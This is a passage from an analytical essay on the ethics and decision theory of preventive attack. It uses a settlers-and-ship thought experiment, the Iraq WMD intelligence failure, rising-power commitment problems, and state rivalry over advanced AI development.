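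The people choosing must also care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees them. Gardiner's example is insurance, where a householder gives up a modest premium for protection against ruin. A strike that might fail guarantees the settlers nothing. Even if it could not fail, they would lose whatever they might have gained from peaceful visitors, and they would kill the crew, whereas the householder gives up only his own money.

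Maximin applies only if the alternatives it rejects have unacceptable outcomes. Doing nothing meets this condition, because the crew might destroy the settlement. But if the settlers can defend themselves well enough, at least one alternative to the strike has an acceptable worst outcome, and the condition is not met. Deterrence helps less, because a threat to burn the ship in retaliation might not work, so the worst outcome is still the loss of the settlement.

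Finally, the outcomes must be realistic, so only credible threats count. The argument for elimination fails this condition even if A cannot watch, deter or defend. The crew could destroy the settlement with their guns, but nothing suggests that they want to. If A can deter them, an attack becomes even less credible. If having guns within range were enough to make a threat credible, every armed ship would meet the condition.

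*There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes Gardiner's claim that his precautionary principle matches people's intuitions about precaution. It argues that a handful of practices from navigation match those intuitions better, and that nobody can rank these practices from weak to strong. If so, someone who wants to eliminate a possible threat cannot defend doing so as just a stronger form of the precaution that everyone accepts.

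Greg Bognar, another critic of Gardiner, would replace maximin with maximizing expected utility, treating outcomes as equally likely when there is no information about them. This could help the defender justify a strike. If the crew are either hostile or peaceful, the chance of an attack is 50%, far above the strike thresholds of 7% and 17% worked out earlier. But if the possibilities are that the crew came to trade, make repairs, fetch water, chart the coast, shelter from a storm or attack, the chance falls to about 16.7%, just under the higher threshold, even though the settlers have learned nothing new about the ship. Hansson uses the term "tuxedo fallacy" for treating real uncertainty as if it came with known odds, like a casino game.

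Buchak's alternative uses probabilities but gives bad outcomes extra weight. For example, a cautious person might weight the better of two outcomes by the square of its probability and give the remaining weight to the worse one. On the settlers' figures, this lowers the strike threshold from 7% to about 6% if A cares nothing for the crew, and from 17% to about 11.5% if A counts their loss as a tenth as bad as its own. If A were more cautious, it could strike at a still lower probability, but never below 5%, the chance that the strike will fail. This is because caution gives extra weight to the catastrophe whether it follows from waiting or from a failed strike.

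This kind of caution therefore gives the defender some of what they want, but much less than premise 5 does. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that such caution is also a better foundation for the precautionary principle than an aversion to unknown probabilities. Buchak recommends being very cautious in this way when choosing for others whose attitudes to risk are unknown, such as future generations. The settlers do not know the crew's attitudes to risk either, and they would be making a choice for the crew that no one on the ship would accept.

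### The invasion of Iraq as precaution

According to Stern and Wiener, the United States and Britain applied the precautionary principle when they invaded Iraq. In 2002, President Bush warned that if his country waited for threats to "fully materialize", it would have waited too long. The same year, the European Union's environment commissioner, Margot Wallström, said that people who smell smoke don't wait until the house is burning down. Stern and Wiener saw a political reversal in which the right tended to favour precaution in national security and oppose it in environmental policy, while the left tended to do the opposite.

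Stern and Wiener cite Olivier Godard's objection that the war did not fit more sophisticated versions of the principle, which require scientific risk analysis, proportionate measures and a comparison of costs and benefits. They agreed that the war matched the more aggressive versions, which lack these safeguards. A defender of premise 5 can hardly appeal to the versions with safeguards, because they require the comparisons that premise 5 leaves out.

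The two governments also shifted the burden of proof to Saddam Hussein by demanding that he show he had no weapons of mass destruction. David Runciman, writing in the London Review of Books (2004), described Tony Blair's case in terms of precaution, which requires people who play down a danger to prove their point. Hussein could hardly have met this burden. Stern and Wiener point out that disclosing some weapons would have raised suspicions that he was hiding more, while denying that he had any would have looked like stonewalling. The crew are in a worse position because they do not know that anyone is demanding proof from them.

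Stern and Wiener then listed the war's good and bad effects, using information available by 2005. They counted the removal of a murderous government among the good effects. A pre-war study by Davis and colleagues had estimated that this would save 10,000 to 20,000 Iraqi lives a year. Soon after the invasion, Libya also agreed to dismantle its nuclear weapons programme, though some observers doubted that the war was the reason.

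Expenses and deaths, however, mounted faster than expected. Davis and colleagues had forecast $125 billion in expenses and about 35,000 deaths over roughly thirty years. Wallsten and Kosec later counted $268 billion and about 32,000 deaths in less than three years.

The war also created new dangers, and because of such dangers, attacking even a real threat may not make anyone safer. Stern and Wiener thought the war might help terrorists recruit, tie down troops needed elsewhere, and make other countries less likely to believe the next warning, even if it was true. An invasion could also scatter dangerous weapons instead of eliminating them, and this danger would have been greater if Iraq had really had them. Iraqi authorities did report the theft of 380 tons of high explosives, which international inspectors had warned the United States to guard.

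Stern and Wiener acknowledged that they had the benefit of hindsight, and some of the effects they listed, such as terrorist recruitment, are hard to measure. Their tally is better evidence that governments overlook the dangers of their own precautions than that preventive war always makes things worse.

They expected supporters of preventive war to object that careful analysis takes too long. They replied that governments had spent months preparing for the Iraq war, and that officials can study likely scenarios in advance. The settlers have only tonight to decide, but they could have discussed what to do about strange ships before one arrived.

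### From chemicals to people

Some of the best arguments for precaution in environmental policy do not apply to a party like B. Steel defends the principle partly on historical grounds. He found that delays in dealing with emerging dangers had often led to serious and lasting harm. He also found that many supposed cases of excessive precaution had led to no regulation, and that most of the others had led to limited measures that were easy to reverse, such as a warning label on American products containing saccharin, an artificial sweetener. This defense does not extend to settlers who burn a ship, because they cannot undo the damage if the ship was harmless.

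Unlike chemicals, people also adapt to precautions taken against them. Stern and Wiener contrast terrorists, who adapt in this way, with earthquakes and asteroids, which do not. When governments put concrete barriers around embassies, terrorists turned to larger explosives. If captains learned that the settlers burned any ship whose purpose was unknown, peaceful ones might stay away and others might arrive with their guns ready. A's precaution could then make the next ship more dangerous than this one.

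Shifting the burden of proof also makes more sense for a company than for the crew. The company stands to profit from its product, probably knows the most about it and can pay for tests. Making it prove the product is safe gives it a reason to gather information it might otherwise avoid. The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri would still divide the burden, requiring people who want to restrict an activity to offer some evidence that it could cause serious harm. The crew have had no chance to offer evidence, and A would judge any they offered while fearing for its own life.

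People also have rights, which chemicals lack. The philosopher Simon Caney defends precaution against climate change because climate change could lead to serious violations of human rights. On his view, we should avoid an action that might plausibly violate rights, however unlikely the violation is, if an alternative would not violate them. This resembles the one percent doctrine, because it treats a plausible violation as if it were certain. But it applies only when the alternative does not threaten anyone's rights. Burning the ship does not qualify unless the crew have lost their right not to be killed.

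Governments have sometimes taken precautions against people without evidence about them as individuals. Stern and Wiener cite the American internment of people of Japanese descent during the Second World War, which they describe as acting on the uncertain risk that some of them might cause serious harm. In 1988, the United States formally apologized and paid compensation to the survivors. It could compensate them because internment, unlike elimination, had left most of the people it targeted alive.

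## What counts as evidence of hostility

Under Steel's test, A would need specific evidence against the crew before precaution could justify acting against them. The ship's guns may count as such evidence, but they should only slightly increase A's confidence that the crew is hostile.

### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely an observation is if B is hostile than if B is not. The odds of hostility are the chance that B is hostile divided by the chance that B is not. After an observation, A multiplies its earlier odds by the likelihood ratio to get the new odds.

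Suppose that 1% of unfamiliar ships are hostile, and that 90% of hostile ships and 60% of peaceful ones carry guns like B's. The guns are then 1.5 times as common on hostile ships as on peaceful ones. Out of 10,000 ships, 90 of the 100 hostile ships and 5,940 of the 9,900 peaceful ones carry the guns. Only 90 of the 6,030 ships with guns are hostile, so seeing the guns raises the probability of hostility from 1% to only about 1.5%.

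Now suppose the scouts catch a party from the ship measuring the settlement's walls at night, which 50% of hostile crews would do but only 1% of peaceful ones. Of the same 10,000 ships, 50 with hostile crews and 99 with peaceful ones would do this. The ratio of the two rates is 50, and the probability that the crew is hostile rises from 1% to about 34%.

If every hostile crew would attack, A needs evidence about 7.5 times as likely from a hostile crew as from one that isn't hostile to raise the probability of hostility from 1% to the lower strike threshold of 7%. To reach the higher threshold of 17%, the evidence must be about 20 times as likely. The guns are much weaker evidence than either threshold requires, although they are the reason A has so much to lose.

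The settlers have little basis for assuming 1%. If they had started at 0.1%, catching the party at the walls would have raised the probability to only about 5%, and if they had started at 10%, to about 85%. But settlers who disagree about the starting figure can still agree on the ratio, and therefore on how much an observation should change the odds.

### Ranking the usual signs

The figures in this table are invented, but the order of the signs reflects how often a peaceful party would have its own reasons to show each one.

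| Sign | Hostile parties that show it | Peaceful parties that show it | Likelihood ratio | A 1% probability becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 1.5% |
| Secrecy | 80% | 40% | 2 | 2% |
| Hostile ideology | 60% | 15% | 4 | 4% |
| Past attacks on others | 40% | 5% | 8 | 7.5% |
| Declared intent to attack A | 30% | 2% | 15 | 13% |
| Preparations aimed at A | 50% | 1% | 50 | 34% |

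Capability is the weakest evidence of hostility because peaceful parties arm themselves too, often because they fear parties like A. Secrecy is only slightly stronger evidence. People hide things from thieves and rivals, and a weak party may hide its weakness. A party may also refuse inspection as a bargaining position. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Can lessons from Iraq be applied to US-Iran tensions?*, Iran kept inspectors out of its Parchin military site while its diplomats privately suggested they expected to settle the matter as part of a broader deal.

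A hostile ideology gives B a motive, but many people who hold violent doctrines never act on them. Past attacks show that B has acted violently, but how strongly they suggest hostility depends on whom B attacked and why. For example, a crew that has burned three settlements on this coast is more alarming than one that once fought off a pirate.

A threat to attack A is even stronger evidence of hostility, unless it is conditional. A frightened but peaceful crew might shout, "Come any closer and we'll shoot." A promise of peace is weak evidence against hostility, because a hostile crew could make it just as easily.

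Preparations are the best evidence when B has to give something up to make them and they would be of little use except in an attack on A. Cleaning the guns is weak evidence, since a crew would do that anyway. Ranking preparations above threats is therefore only a rough guide, and a threat that specified the day of the attack could easily outweigh an ambiguous preparation.

Multiplying the likelihood ratios of several signs is valid only if the signs are independent. Suppose three scouts each report something that is five times as likely if the other side is hostile as if it is not. If they saw three separate things, the combined ratio is 125, and the probability of hostility rises from 1% to about 56%. If all three are repeating what one fisherman told them, the ratio is still 5, and the probability rises only to about 5%.

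### Good conduct that might be faked

Suppose the crew spend their days fishing and mending sails. A suspicious settler might say that this proves nothing, because a hostile crew would do the same to put the settlement off its guard. If hostile crews can fake peaceful conduct perfectly, the settler is right. The conduct is equally likely whether or not the crew are hostile, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability of hostility stays at 1%.

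Seeing a crew fish does not make it more likely that the crew is hostile. It would do so only if hostile crews fished more often than peaceful ones, and the settler has given no reason to think they do.

A hostile crew would also find it hard to keep up a perfect pretence, because it has to scout the target and practise the attack, and a member may get drunk and talk. If a hostile crew has a 10% chance of giving itself away each week, its chance of getting through twenty weeks without a slip is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If peaceful crews never do anything that looks like a slip, twenty weeks without one reduce the probability of hostility from 1% to about 0.12%.

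This calculation assumes that all hostile crews are equally likely to give themselves away. If half of them never did, no amount of good conduct would bring the probability of hostility below about 0.5%. The suspicious settler is therefore right that good conduct can reassure A only so far, but it still reassures A somewhat unless every hostile crew can fake it perfectly. The settlers don't have twenty weeks to gather this evidence, but states often have years.

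### When suspicion becomes unfalsifiable

Some people would read anything B did as a sign of hostility. They would suspect the crew of spying for accepting a dinner invitation and of plotting for declining one. Such suspicion is unfalsifiable, meaning no observation could count against it.

It is also a mistake about probability for A to treat both accepting and declining the invitation as evidence of hostility. If one answer makes hostility more likely, the other must make it less likely. Suppose the initial probability of hostility is 1%, and 80% of hostile crews would accept the invitation, compared with 50% of peaceful ones. Accepting then raises the probability of hostility to 1.6%. Declining lowers it to 0.4%, because only 20% of hostile crews would decline, compared with 50% of peaceful ones.

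If finding hidden weapons would make A more afraid, finding none should make it less afraid, and a more thorough search should reduce its fear more. If B hides its weapons too well for any search to find them, an empty search doesn't change the probability that B has them, and there was no point in searching.

A party under this kind of suspicion has no good way to clear itself. The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *Reports, politics, and intelligence failures* (2006), quotes an Iranian president who asked, about his country's nuclear programme, "How can you prove that you are not a bad person?" Jervis thought the West's suspicions of Iran were justified. The question was still fair, although a guilty government could ask it as easily as an innocent one.

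Trust can be unfalsifiable too. Jervis describes how American intelligence analysts believed in 1978 that the Shah of Iran would crack down if unrest became serious. When he did not, they took this as evidence that he had things under control. In 1941, Stalin and most British officials believed that Hitler would make demands before attacking the Soviet Union, and only the attack could prove them wrong. A can guard against both mistakes by deciding, before looking at the evidence, what it would expect to see if it were wrong about B.

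### What Dipert requires A to know

In *Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the Morality of War* (2006), the philosopher Randall Dipert argues that preventive war is justified in rare cases, depending on what the attacker knows. He imagines a neighbour who has attacked your family before, has sworn to do it again, and has just received a weapon such as a mortar. The police won't help, you don't know when he will use the weapon, and disabling it would probably kill him. Dipert thinks you may attack first if your grounds for believing all this are strong enough.

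Dipert lists four facts that together would justify state A in using force against state B: B poses a substantial threat to A's existence, B will eventually attack, the attack will be unjustified, and waiting for it would seriously increase the risk to A. A must also have strong, objective grounds for believing each of these, not just a feeling of certainty. It must have made a reasonable effort to find contrary evidence and found nothing substantial. Dipert assumes throughout that A has already exhausted the alternatives to force.

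He wants the evidence of B's belligerence and of its weapons to be overwhelming, and he rules out war on evidence that makes them merely "somewhat likely". He considers it a wise rule of thumb to wait until an attack is imminent, because people usually know more as an expected attack gets closer, but he does not insist on it. The settlers would fail his test anyway, because they have seen the guns but have no grounds for believing that the crew will ever attack. Although he defends preventive war, he would not let them burn the ship.

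His conditions are harder to meet than they look. If A is 90% sure of each of the four facts, and the facts are independent, it is only about 66% sure of all four. To be 90% sure of all four, it would have to be about 97% sure of each. Reaching 90% on the second fact alone, starting from 1%, would take evidence about 890 times more likely if the other side is hostile than if it is not. The evidence from the party measuring the walls is only 50 times more likely.

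Dipert also requires A to check how often its sources have been right in the past. This can matter as much as what they report. Suppose the scouts always report real preparations, but also report them 5% of the time when there are none. Their report would then raise the probability of hostility from 1% to about 8%, whereas seeing the preparations directly would raise it to 34%. Most of the reports would be false alarms because peaceful crews greatly outnumber hostile ones.

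To estimate how much certainty is enough, Dipert ran computer simulations of repeated conflicts in which some players attacked preventively. When much more than 10% of preventive attacks were mistaken, the total destruction to both sides increased, so he suggested that an attacker should be right about 90% of the time. He admitted that this figure was highly sensitive to his choice of payoffs. The figure is also a poor guide to elimination, because his players survived each attack and fought thousands more rounds.

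A 10% limit on mistaken attacks also needs careful wording. It could mean that no more than one preventive war in ten is a mistake, which is strict, or that A may attack up to one in ten of the peaceful parties it meets, which is very permissive. When only 1% of parties are hostile, A could stay within the second limit and still destroy about ten peaceful parties for every hostile one.

### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

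American intelligence agencies knew far more about Iraq than the settlers know about the ship. In October 2002, they jointly estimated that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme and could have a bomb by the end of the decade. They also believed it had biological weapons, mobile facilities for making them, and probably up to 500 metric tons of chemical weapons. After the invasion in March 2003, the Iraq Survey Group, which investigated these programmes, found no sign that Iraq had tried to revive its nuclear programme after 1991. It also found no biological stockpiles or mobile facilities, and no substantial stocks of chemical weapons.

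President Bush appointed a commission to explain the intelligence error about Iraq's weapons. According to the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, the analysts started from Iraq's past. Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons, had hidden an advanced nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and had never accounted for some of his old stocks. The commission thought this history made it reasonable to suspect that he still had weapons. But the analysts came to presume that he did, and began to require proof that he did not.

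American analysts' main evidence of a nuclear programme was that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which could be used in centrifuges for enriching uranium. But the tubes were made of the same material, and to exactly the same dimensions, as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Iraq would have had a good reason to buy them even without a nuclear programme. When Iraq said that they were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. Army specialists advised that Iraq's specifications were too exacting for rockets, but they did not know the specifications of the Iraqi rocket or of comparable American ones. The WMD Commission concluded that analysts had built "a theory that almost could not be disproved".

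Nearly all the information about mobile biological facilities came from one man, codenamed Curveball, who had made it up. When images from 2001 contradicted him, analysts put the discrepancy down to Iraqi deception. They also treated his story as evidence of chemical weapons. One senior analyst said that he and his colleagues had been coming to think that Iraq did not have much of a chemical programme, until Curveball's reports persuaded them that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too.

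The people deciding on war could not easily see how weak this evidence was. The commission found that analysts had failed to explain how much of their case rested on assumptions. Congress also had a public version of the estimate, released a week before lawmakers were to vote on the use of force. The Carnegie Endowment found striking differences between that version and the classified original.

Saddam had secretly destroyed his weapons in 1991, but he went on behaving as if he had something to hide. Opinio Juris' *What Was Saddam Thinking?* (2006), which summarizes a Pentagon study of his government, reports that he wanted others in the region to think he might still have them. In the last months before the war he decided to cooperate fully with inspectors, but he had lied so often that nobody believed him. Sanctions put him in much the same bind that Stern and Wiener described. Målfrid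 Braut-Hegghammer's *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020) explains that further revelations and continued denial both made it unlikely that other countries would lift their sanctions on Iraq.

According to OODA Loop, a security news service, American intelligence intercepted Iraqi messages about obeying the weapons inspectors and mistook them for messages about hiding weapons. An order to clear chemical agents from a site would be expected whether Iraq was complying or hiding them. Better spies might not have helped much. Time's *What Saddam Was Really Thinking* describes the shock of Iraqi generals when Saddam told them in late 2002 that they would have to fight without such weapons, so a spy among them before then would probably have reported in good faith that the weapons existed.

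Analysts wrongly inferred from Iraq's concealment that it had weapons. They assumed that a country with nothing to hide would not behave as Iraq did. Walter Slocombe, a member of the commission, complained that they had not asked what Iraq would look like if it had no weapons programmes, according to the Wilson Center's *The WMD Commission Report*. Without an answer, they could not estimate how much more likely Iraq was to be evasive if it had weapons than if it did not. Suppose that they started at a 50% probability of weapons, and that 90% of armed regimes in Iraq's position would be evasive. If only 10% of disarmed regimes would be, the evasion raises the probability of weapons to 90%. If 70% would be, because they fear their neighbours or want to look strong, the probability rises only to about 56%. In its own review, which the National Security Archive (2012) obtained, the CIA similarly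 faulted analysts for not looking at the deception "through an Iraqi prism".

Jervis, who led a small team that studied the failure, was more forgiving. In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), he argued that the analysts had made serious errors but their conclusions were not unreasonable. Better work would have made them less certain, but would not have led them to conclude that Iraq was disarmed. This seems right, given Saddam's record, and it means that even after using the evidence carefully, A would have seen a substantial probability that B was armed.

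That would still have been the probability that B had weapons, not the probability that it would attack. A review of the commission's work published by the Arms Control Association notes that there was no evidence Iraq intended to attack the United States or its forces directly. Debs and Monteiro still think the invasion can be explained as a rational attempt to stop Iraq from acquiring nuclear weapons, which would have shifted the balance of power. But a state can fear losing power to a rival without evidence that the rival will attack it.

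Dipert thought it was highly rational to believe that Iraq had chemical weapons, even though it had none. He doubted that these weapons alone posed a serious enough threat to justify the war, and he judged that the evidence of nuclear and biological weapons was almost certainly too weak. He also wanted the attacking country to be able to persuade like-minded countries, preferably ones with their own intelligence services, and thought that the support of Britain, Italy, Spain and Poland probably met this condition. Yet other major intelligence services had made the same mistake as the American ones. Jacques Chirac, the French president and one of the few doubters, remarked that intelligence services "intoxicate each other".

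Saddam hoped to rebuild his arsenal once sanctions ended, according to the Iraq Survey Group. His main reason was Iran, which his senior officials considered Iraq's principal enemy in the region.

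## What waiting costs and what it reveals

Good evidence about B takes time to gather, but in practice A can often wait, watch B, and strike later if the evidence suggests that B is hostile. The argument for elimination leaves out this option because it assumes that A has no time. Under premises 3 and 4, A must either burn the ship tonight or never burn it. The formula for the strike threshold also leaves out waiting, since it compares only striking now with leaving B alone for good.

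### The value of delay

The earlier example assumed a loss of 100 from an attack, a loss of 2 from the operation itself, a 5% chance that the operation fails, and no weight on B's losses. Those figures gave a threshold of 7%. Suppose A puts the chance that B is hostile at 10%, and suppose a hostile B will attack sooner or later. Leaving B alone for good has an expected loss of 10 and striking now has an expected loss of 7, so striking is the better of these two options.

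Now suppose a trader who speaks the crew's language will return in a month and can find out for certain whether they are hostile. A hostile crew has a 10% chance of attacking before then. If A waits, there is a 1% chance that the crew are hostile and attack within the month, which adds 1 to the expected loss. There is a 9% chance that they are hostile but have not yet attacked, in which case A learns the truth and strikes at an expected loss of 7, adding 0.63. If the crew are peaceful, A loses nothing. The total expected loss is about 1.6, less than a quarter of the loss from striking now.

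Waiting can therefore be the better choice even when the probability of attack is above the strike threshold. If A strikes now, it bears the losses of a strike in every case, including the nine in ten where it didn't need to strike. Counting the crew's deaths would further strengthen the case for waiting.

With this test available, A should strike at once only if it puts the chance of hostility above about 43%. The test doesn't have to be perfect. If the trader misses one hostile crew in five and wrongly accuses one peaceful crew in ten, waiting has an expected loss of about 3.9. But delay helps only through what A can learn or do in that time. If A would learn nothing during the month and strike at the end of it anyway, the expected loss is about 7.9, which is worse than striking now.

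A may learn something unwelcome. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, the political scientist Robert Powell (2006) describes how Britain gradually made up its mind about Hitler. Shortly after Germany annexed Austria, Alexander Cadogan of the Foreign Office thought this might be the first step in an expansion eastwards, but he warned against rushing to conclusions. Britain and France made larger and larger concessions to try to satisfy Germany. A few days before the war began, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler if he really wanted land in the east. Britain had found out what it needed to know, but the concessions had given Germany Czechoslovak territory that was a source of military power.

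### When the window closes

A defender of premise 4 will object that the trader's test is useful only if A can still strike in a month. By then the ship may have moved to deeper water, where a strike is more likely to fail. On the same figures, striking now is better only if the later strike would have more than about a 65% chance of failing, thirteen times tonight's chance. If the danger is instead that A will be unable to strike at all, the chance of that must be above about 64%. Premise 4 is only that A "may" be unable to strike later, which would be true whether the chance were 5% or 95%.

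But if the settlers can learn nothing about the crew before the tide, and the ship will certainly be out of reach afterwards, waiting amounts to leaving B alone for good. The choice is again between leaving B alone, with an expected loss of 10, and striking, with an expected loss of 7, so they should strike.

However, that result depends on the 10% chance that the crew are hostile. If the chance is 1%, the settlers lose 7 by striking and only 1 by letting the window close for ever. A closing window can be a reason for A to strike sooner if a strike was already worth making. But because it doesn't make B more likely to attack, it cannot make a strike worthwhile when the probability of attack is below the threshold.

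Even if the window is sure to close, A has some time before it does. The torch-bearers could hide near the ship and watch the crew until shortly before the tide turns. Some writers on self-defence define imminence by this last chance to stop an attack, instead of by how soon the attack will come. A may also be able to keep the window open, for example by building boats that could reach the ship in deep water.

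### Rising powers and their promises

A state usually loses its chance to eliminate a possible threat from another state because the other state is growing stronger. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) asks why rational states would fight over such a shift in power. War harms both sides, so there is always some peaceful settlement they would both prefer. He answers that the rising state cannot credibly promise to keep to the settlement once it is strong enough to demand more.

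Suppose A and B are neighbouring states that share a fishing ground. A war would give the winner the whole ground permanently but destroy a fifth of the catch. B is building a new fleet that will raise its chance of winning from 20% this year to 70% from next year on.

| Share of the original catch | This year | From next year |
|---|---|---|
| What B can expect from a war | 16% | 56% |
| What A can expect from a war | 64% | 24% |
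| The most A can keep in peace | 84% | 44% |

If A fights now, it can expect 64% of the catch. If A waits until next year, B will accept no less than the 56% it could then expect from a war, which leaves A at most 44%. Both would do better if B agreed to take 30% permanently, since A would get 70% instead of 64% and B would get 30% instead of 16%. But A fights now because it knows that B could break the agreement next year and demand 56%, and no higher authority would stop it.

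According to Powell, this kind of war breaks out when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than what the two sides together would save by keeping the peace. In the example, B's expected share from a war rises by 40% of the catch, while peace saves only 20%. If B's chance of winning rose only to 30%, its expected share would rise by 8% of the catch. A could then keep up to 76% in peace and would have no reason to fight.

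The shift also has to be rapid. Suppose each state values next year's catch at 95% of this year's, and B's strength grows steadily over nine years. B could let A take the whole catch for those nine years and 44% afterwards, which is worth slightly more to A than a war. If the same shift takes one year, that year's entire catch is far too little to compensate A.

These models give A a reason to strike first that differs from the one in the five-premise argument. As Fearon stresses, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it does not fear an attack. The two states also understand each other's motives perfectly, so A's reason to strike does not depend on what it cannot rule out. Fearon accepts that uncertainty about intentions can lead to war, but he treats it as a separate cause.

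The tide does cause a large and rapid shift in power, since the settlers can burn the ship tonight and probably can't tomorrow. But B's growing strength harms A only if their interests conflict, as the two states' interests do over the fish. The settlers know of nothing that the crew want from them.

Even when states have such a conflict, fear of a rising power may not be enough to start a war. In 1914, German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might never have attacked, but a stronger Russia could have pressed its interests in the Balkans at Austria's expense, and it could not credibly promise to hold back. Fearon thinks this made German leaders much more willing to risk war. But at the start of the crisis they seem to have hoped that Russia would give way, so he doubts that preventive reasoning alone produced the war.

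A rising state can sometimes remove the problem by giving away part of its new strength. Fearon sees this in the older European practice of compensation, in which a state that gained territory let its rivals make matching gains. In the fishing example, B could stop building its fleet halfway, or hand some of the ships to A.

Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that the standard account does not specify how fighting solves the problem. In the example, the winner keeps all the ground forever. If A won and B then built another fleet, A would face the same choice a few years later. Eliminating B would prevent that, which is part of its appeal, but wars between states rarely eliminate one of them permanently.

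Powell also describes a cause of war that requires no shift in power. A state may prefer to fight if deterring an attack year after year would cost more in the long run than trying to eliminate the threat. Suppose the settlers' lookouts cost 0.5 a year for ever, and the settlers discount the future at the same rate as the two fishing states. The lookouts then cost a discounted total of 10, compared with 7 for burning the ship.

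This is closer to the settlers' problem, because they might have to guard forever against a party they can never rule out as a threat. But they could also dismiss the lookouts. If the chance of an attack is 1%, leaving the settlement unguarded has an expected loss of 1, which is less than the loss from either the lookouts or the fire.

### Preventive wars that did not happen

From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs, and some eminent people wanted to act before the Soviet Union built its own. In those years, the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic weapons. He hoped the threat would be enough, but at times he was prepared to go to war. He later denied having supported preventive war, then admitted it in a BBC interview in 1959.

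The mathematician John von Neumann, one of the founders of game theory, was less patient. *Life* magazine's 1957 obituary quoted him as saying, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" This makes sense for someone who is certain that war is coming. If p is close to 1, A has little to learn by waiting, and every day of delay helps the enemy.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The following April, NSC-68, a policy paper for President Truman, considered a preventive attack and advised against it. NSC-68 estimated that atomic bombing alone would not make the Soviet Union surrender, and that Soviet forces could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. It also said that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. Truman publicly rejected preventive war later that year.

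The United States faced a similar choice over China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The programme alarmed President Kennedy, and in July 1963 his envoy Averell Harriman sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about stopping it. Khrushchev showed little interest. In September 1964, President Johnson's senior advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked attack on its nuclear sites, and China tested one a month later.

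Neither country has used a nuclear weapon against the United States. Less than eight years after China's test, President Nixon went to Beijing to seek better relations. The Soviet Union remained an enemy for four decades and built an arsenal that could have destroyed the United States. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war.

Two peaceful outcomes are weak evidence about how great the danger was, so they don't show that the advocates of attack were wrong. If each decision to wait had carried a 10% chance of nuclear war, both would still have turned out well 81% of the time. With a 1% risk, that figure would be 98%, which gives a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2 between the two views. The record is also skewed, because if waiting had led to nuclear war, few people might have survived to write about it. And leaders may have turned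 down the strikes that looked least likely to succeed, in which case their restraint is weak evidence about strikes with better odds.

The cases count heavily against the belief that war was certain to come within a few decades, since those decades passed without one. They also show that A can wait without trusting B. The United States watched both countries closely and kept enough weapons to retaliate.

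### States that fear a rival's AI

Some writers expect the same problem to arise over artificial intelligence (AI). Here, B is a state whose research might give it a decisive strategic advantage (the power to impose its will on other states indefinitely), and A is a rival deciding whether to stop it. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's account to this situation and argues that commitment problems in particular add to a significant risk of war before anyone builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

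Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give several reasons to doubt that states would go this far. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while it remains theoretical. An attack might not eliminate the rival's programme. The leading countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over research that looks harmless. In the strike threshold, f would be very high. If an attack had a 30% chance of starting a nuclear war, and A feared that as much as domination by B, A would need to put the chance of domination above 30% to justify attacking.

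They still think a state might take the risk, as the United States did over Cuba. This would be especially likely if the state could see its rival's AI rapidly improving itself. That would be strong evidence of what the rival could soon do, though not of what it intended to do.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang propose that states deter their rivals by threatening to sabotage any AI project that comes close to giving a rival dominance. States would begin with covert interference and cyberattacks, and could escalate to bombing data centres. Sabotage is milder than elimination, because it may only delay a project and need not kill anyone. But as in premise 5, A would act on what B was able to do, without evidence that B intended any harm.

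The threat of sabotage can deter a rival only if states can tell how far the rival's project has got and the sabotage would work. Rendall and colleagues raise doubts about both. AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and assessments of its capabilities are often wrong. A state that misjudged its rival's progress might attack a project that was far from dominance or overlook one that was close to it. Cyberattacks may also not be enough, and bombing a nuclear power's data centres could start the war the threat was meant to prevent.

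Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race in which waiting has no value at all. "Preemption" here means deploying artificial general intelligence before a rival does, and neither side attacks the other. The first state to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π the AI is safe and that state wins a prize V, while the other gets nothing. With probability 1 − π the AI causes a catastrophe, and both states lose D. Their expected payoffs are:

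Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares them. Leading is better than following whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is. For example, if π is 0.5, V is 50, D is 100 and I is 1, the leader expects to lose 26 and the follower expects to lose 50. Each state would rather deploy first, although both would be better off if neither did. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that holds back can expect to survive, so a more destructive war gives it more reason not to strike first.

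The result depends on the assumption that if one state waits, the other will go ahead just as dangerously. Tan cites an opposing model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which states can sustain cooperation if the harm from unsafe AI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan replies that their model covers the choice before a race begins, while his starts once the race is under way. Even in his model, safety research raises π over time, so both states would face less danger if they both waited, but they deploy early because neither can count on the other to wait.

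Tan proposes, among other remedies, that the winner share the prize. As the follower's share approaches half, the prize needed to make leading worthwhile grows without limit. But the winner would have to hand over the share after gaining overwhelming power, and Fearon and Powell say a rising state cannot credibly make promises of this kind.

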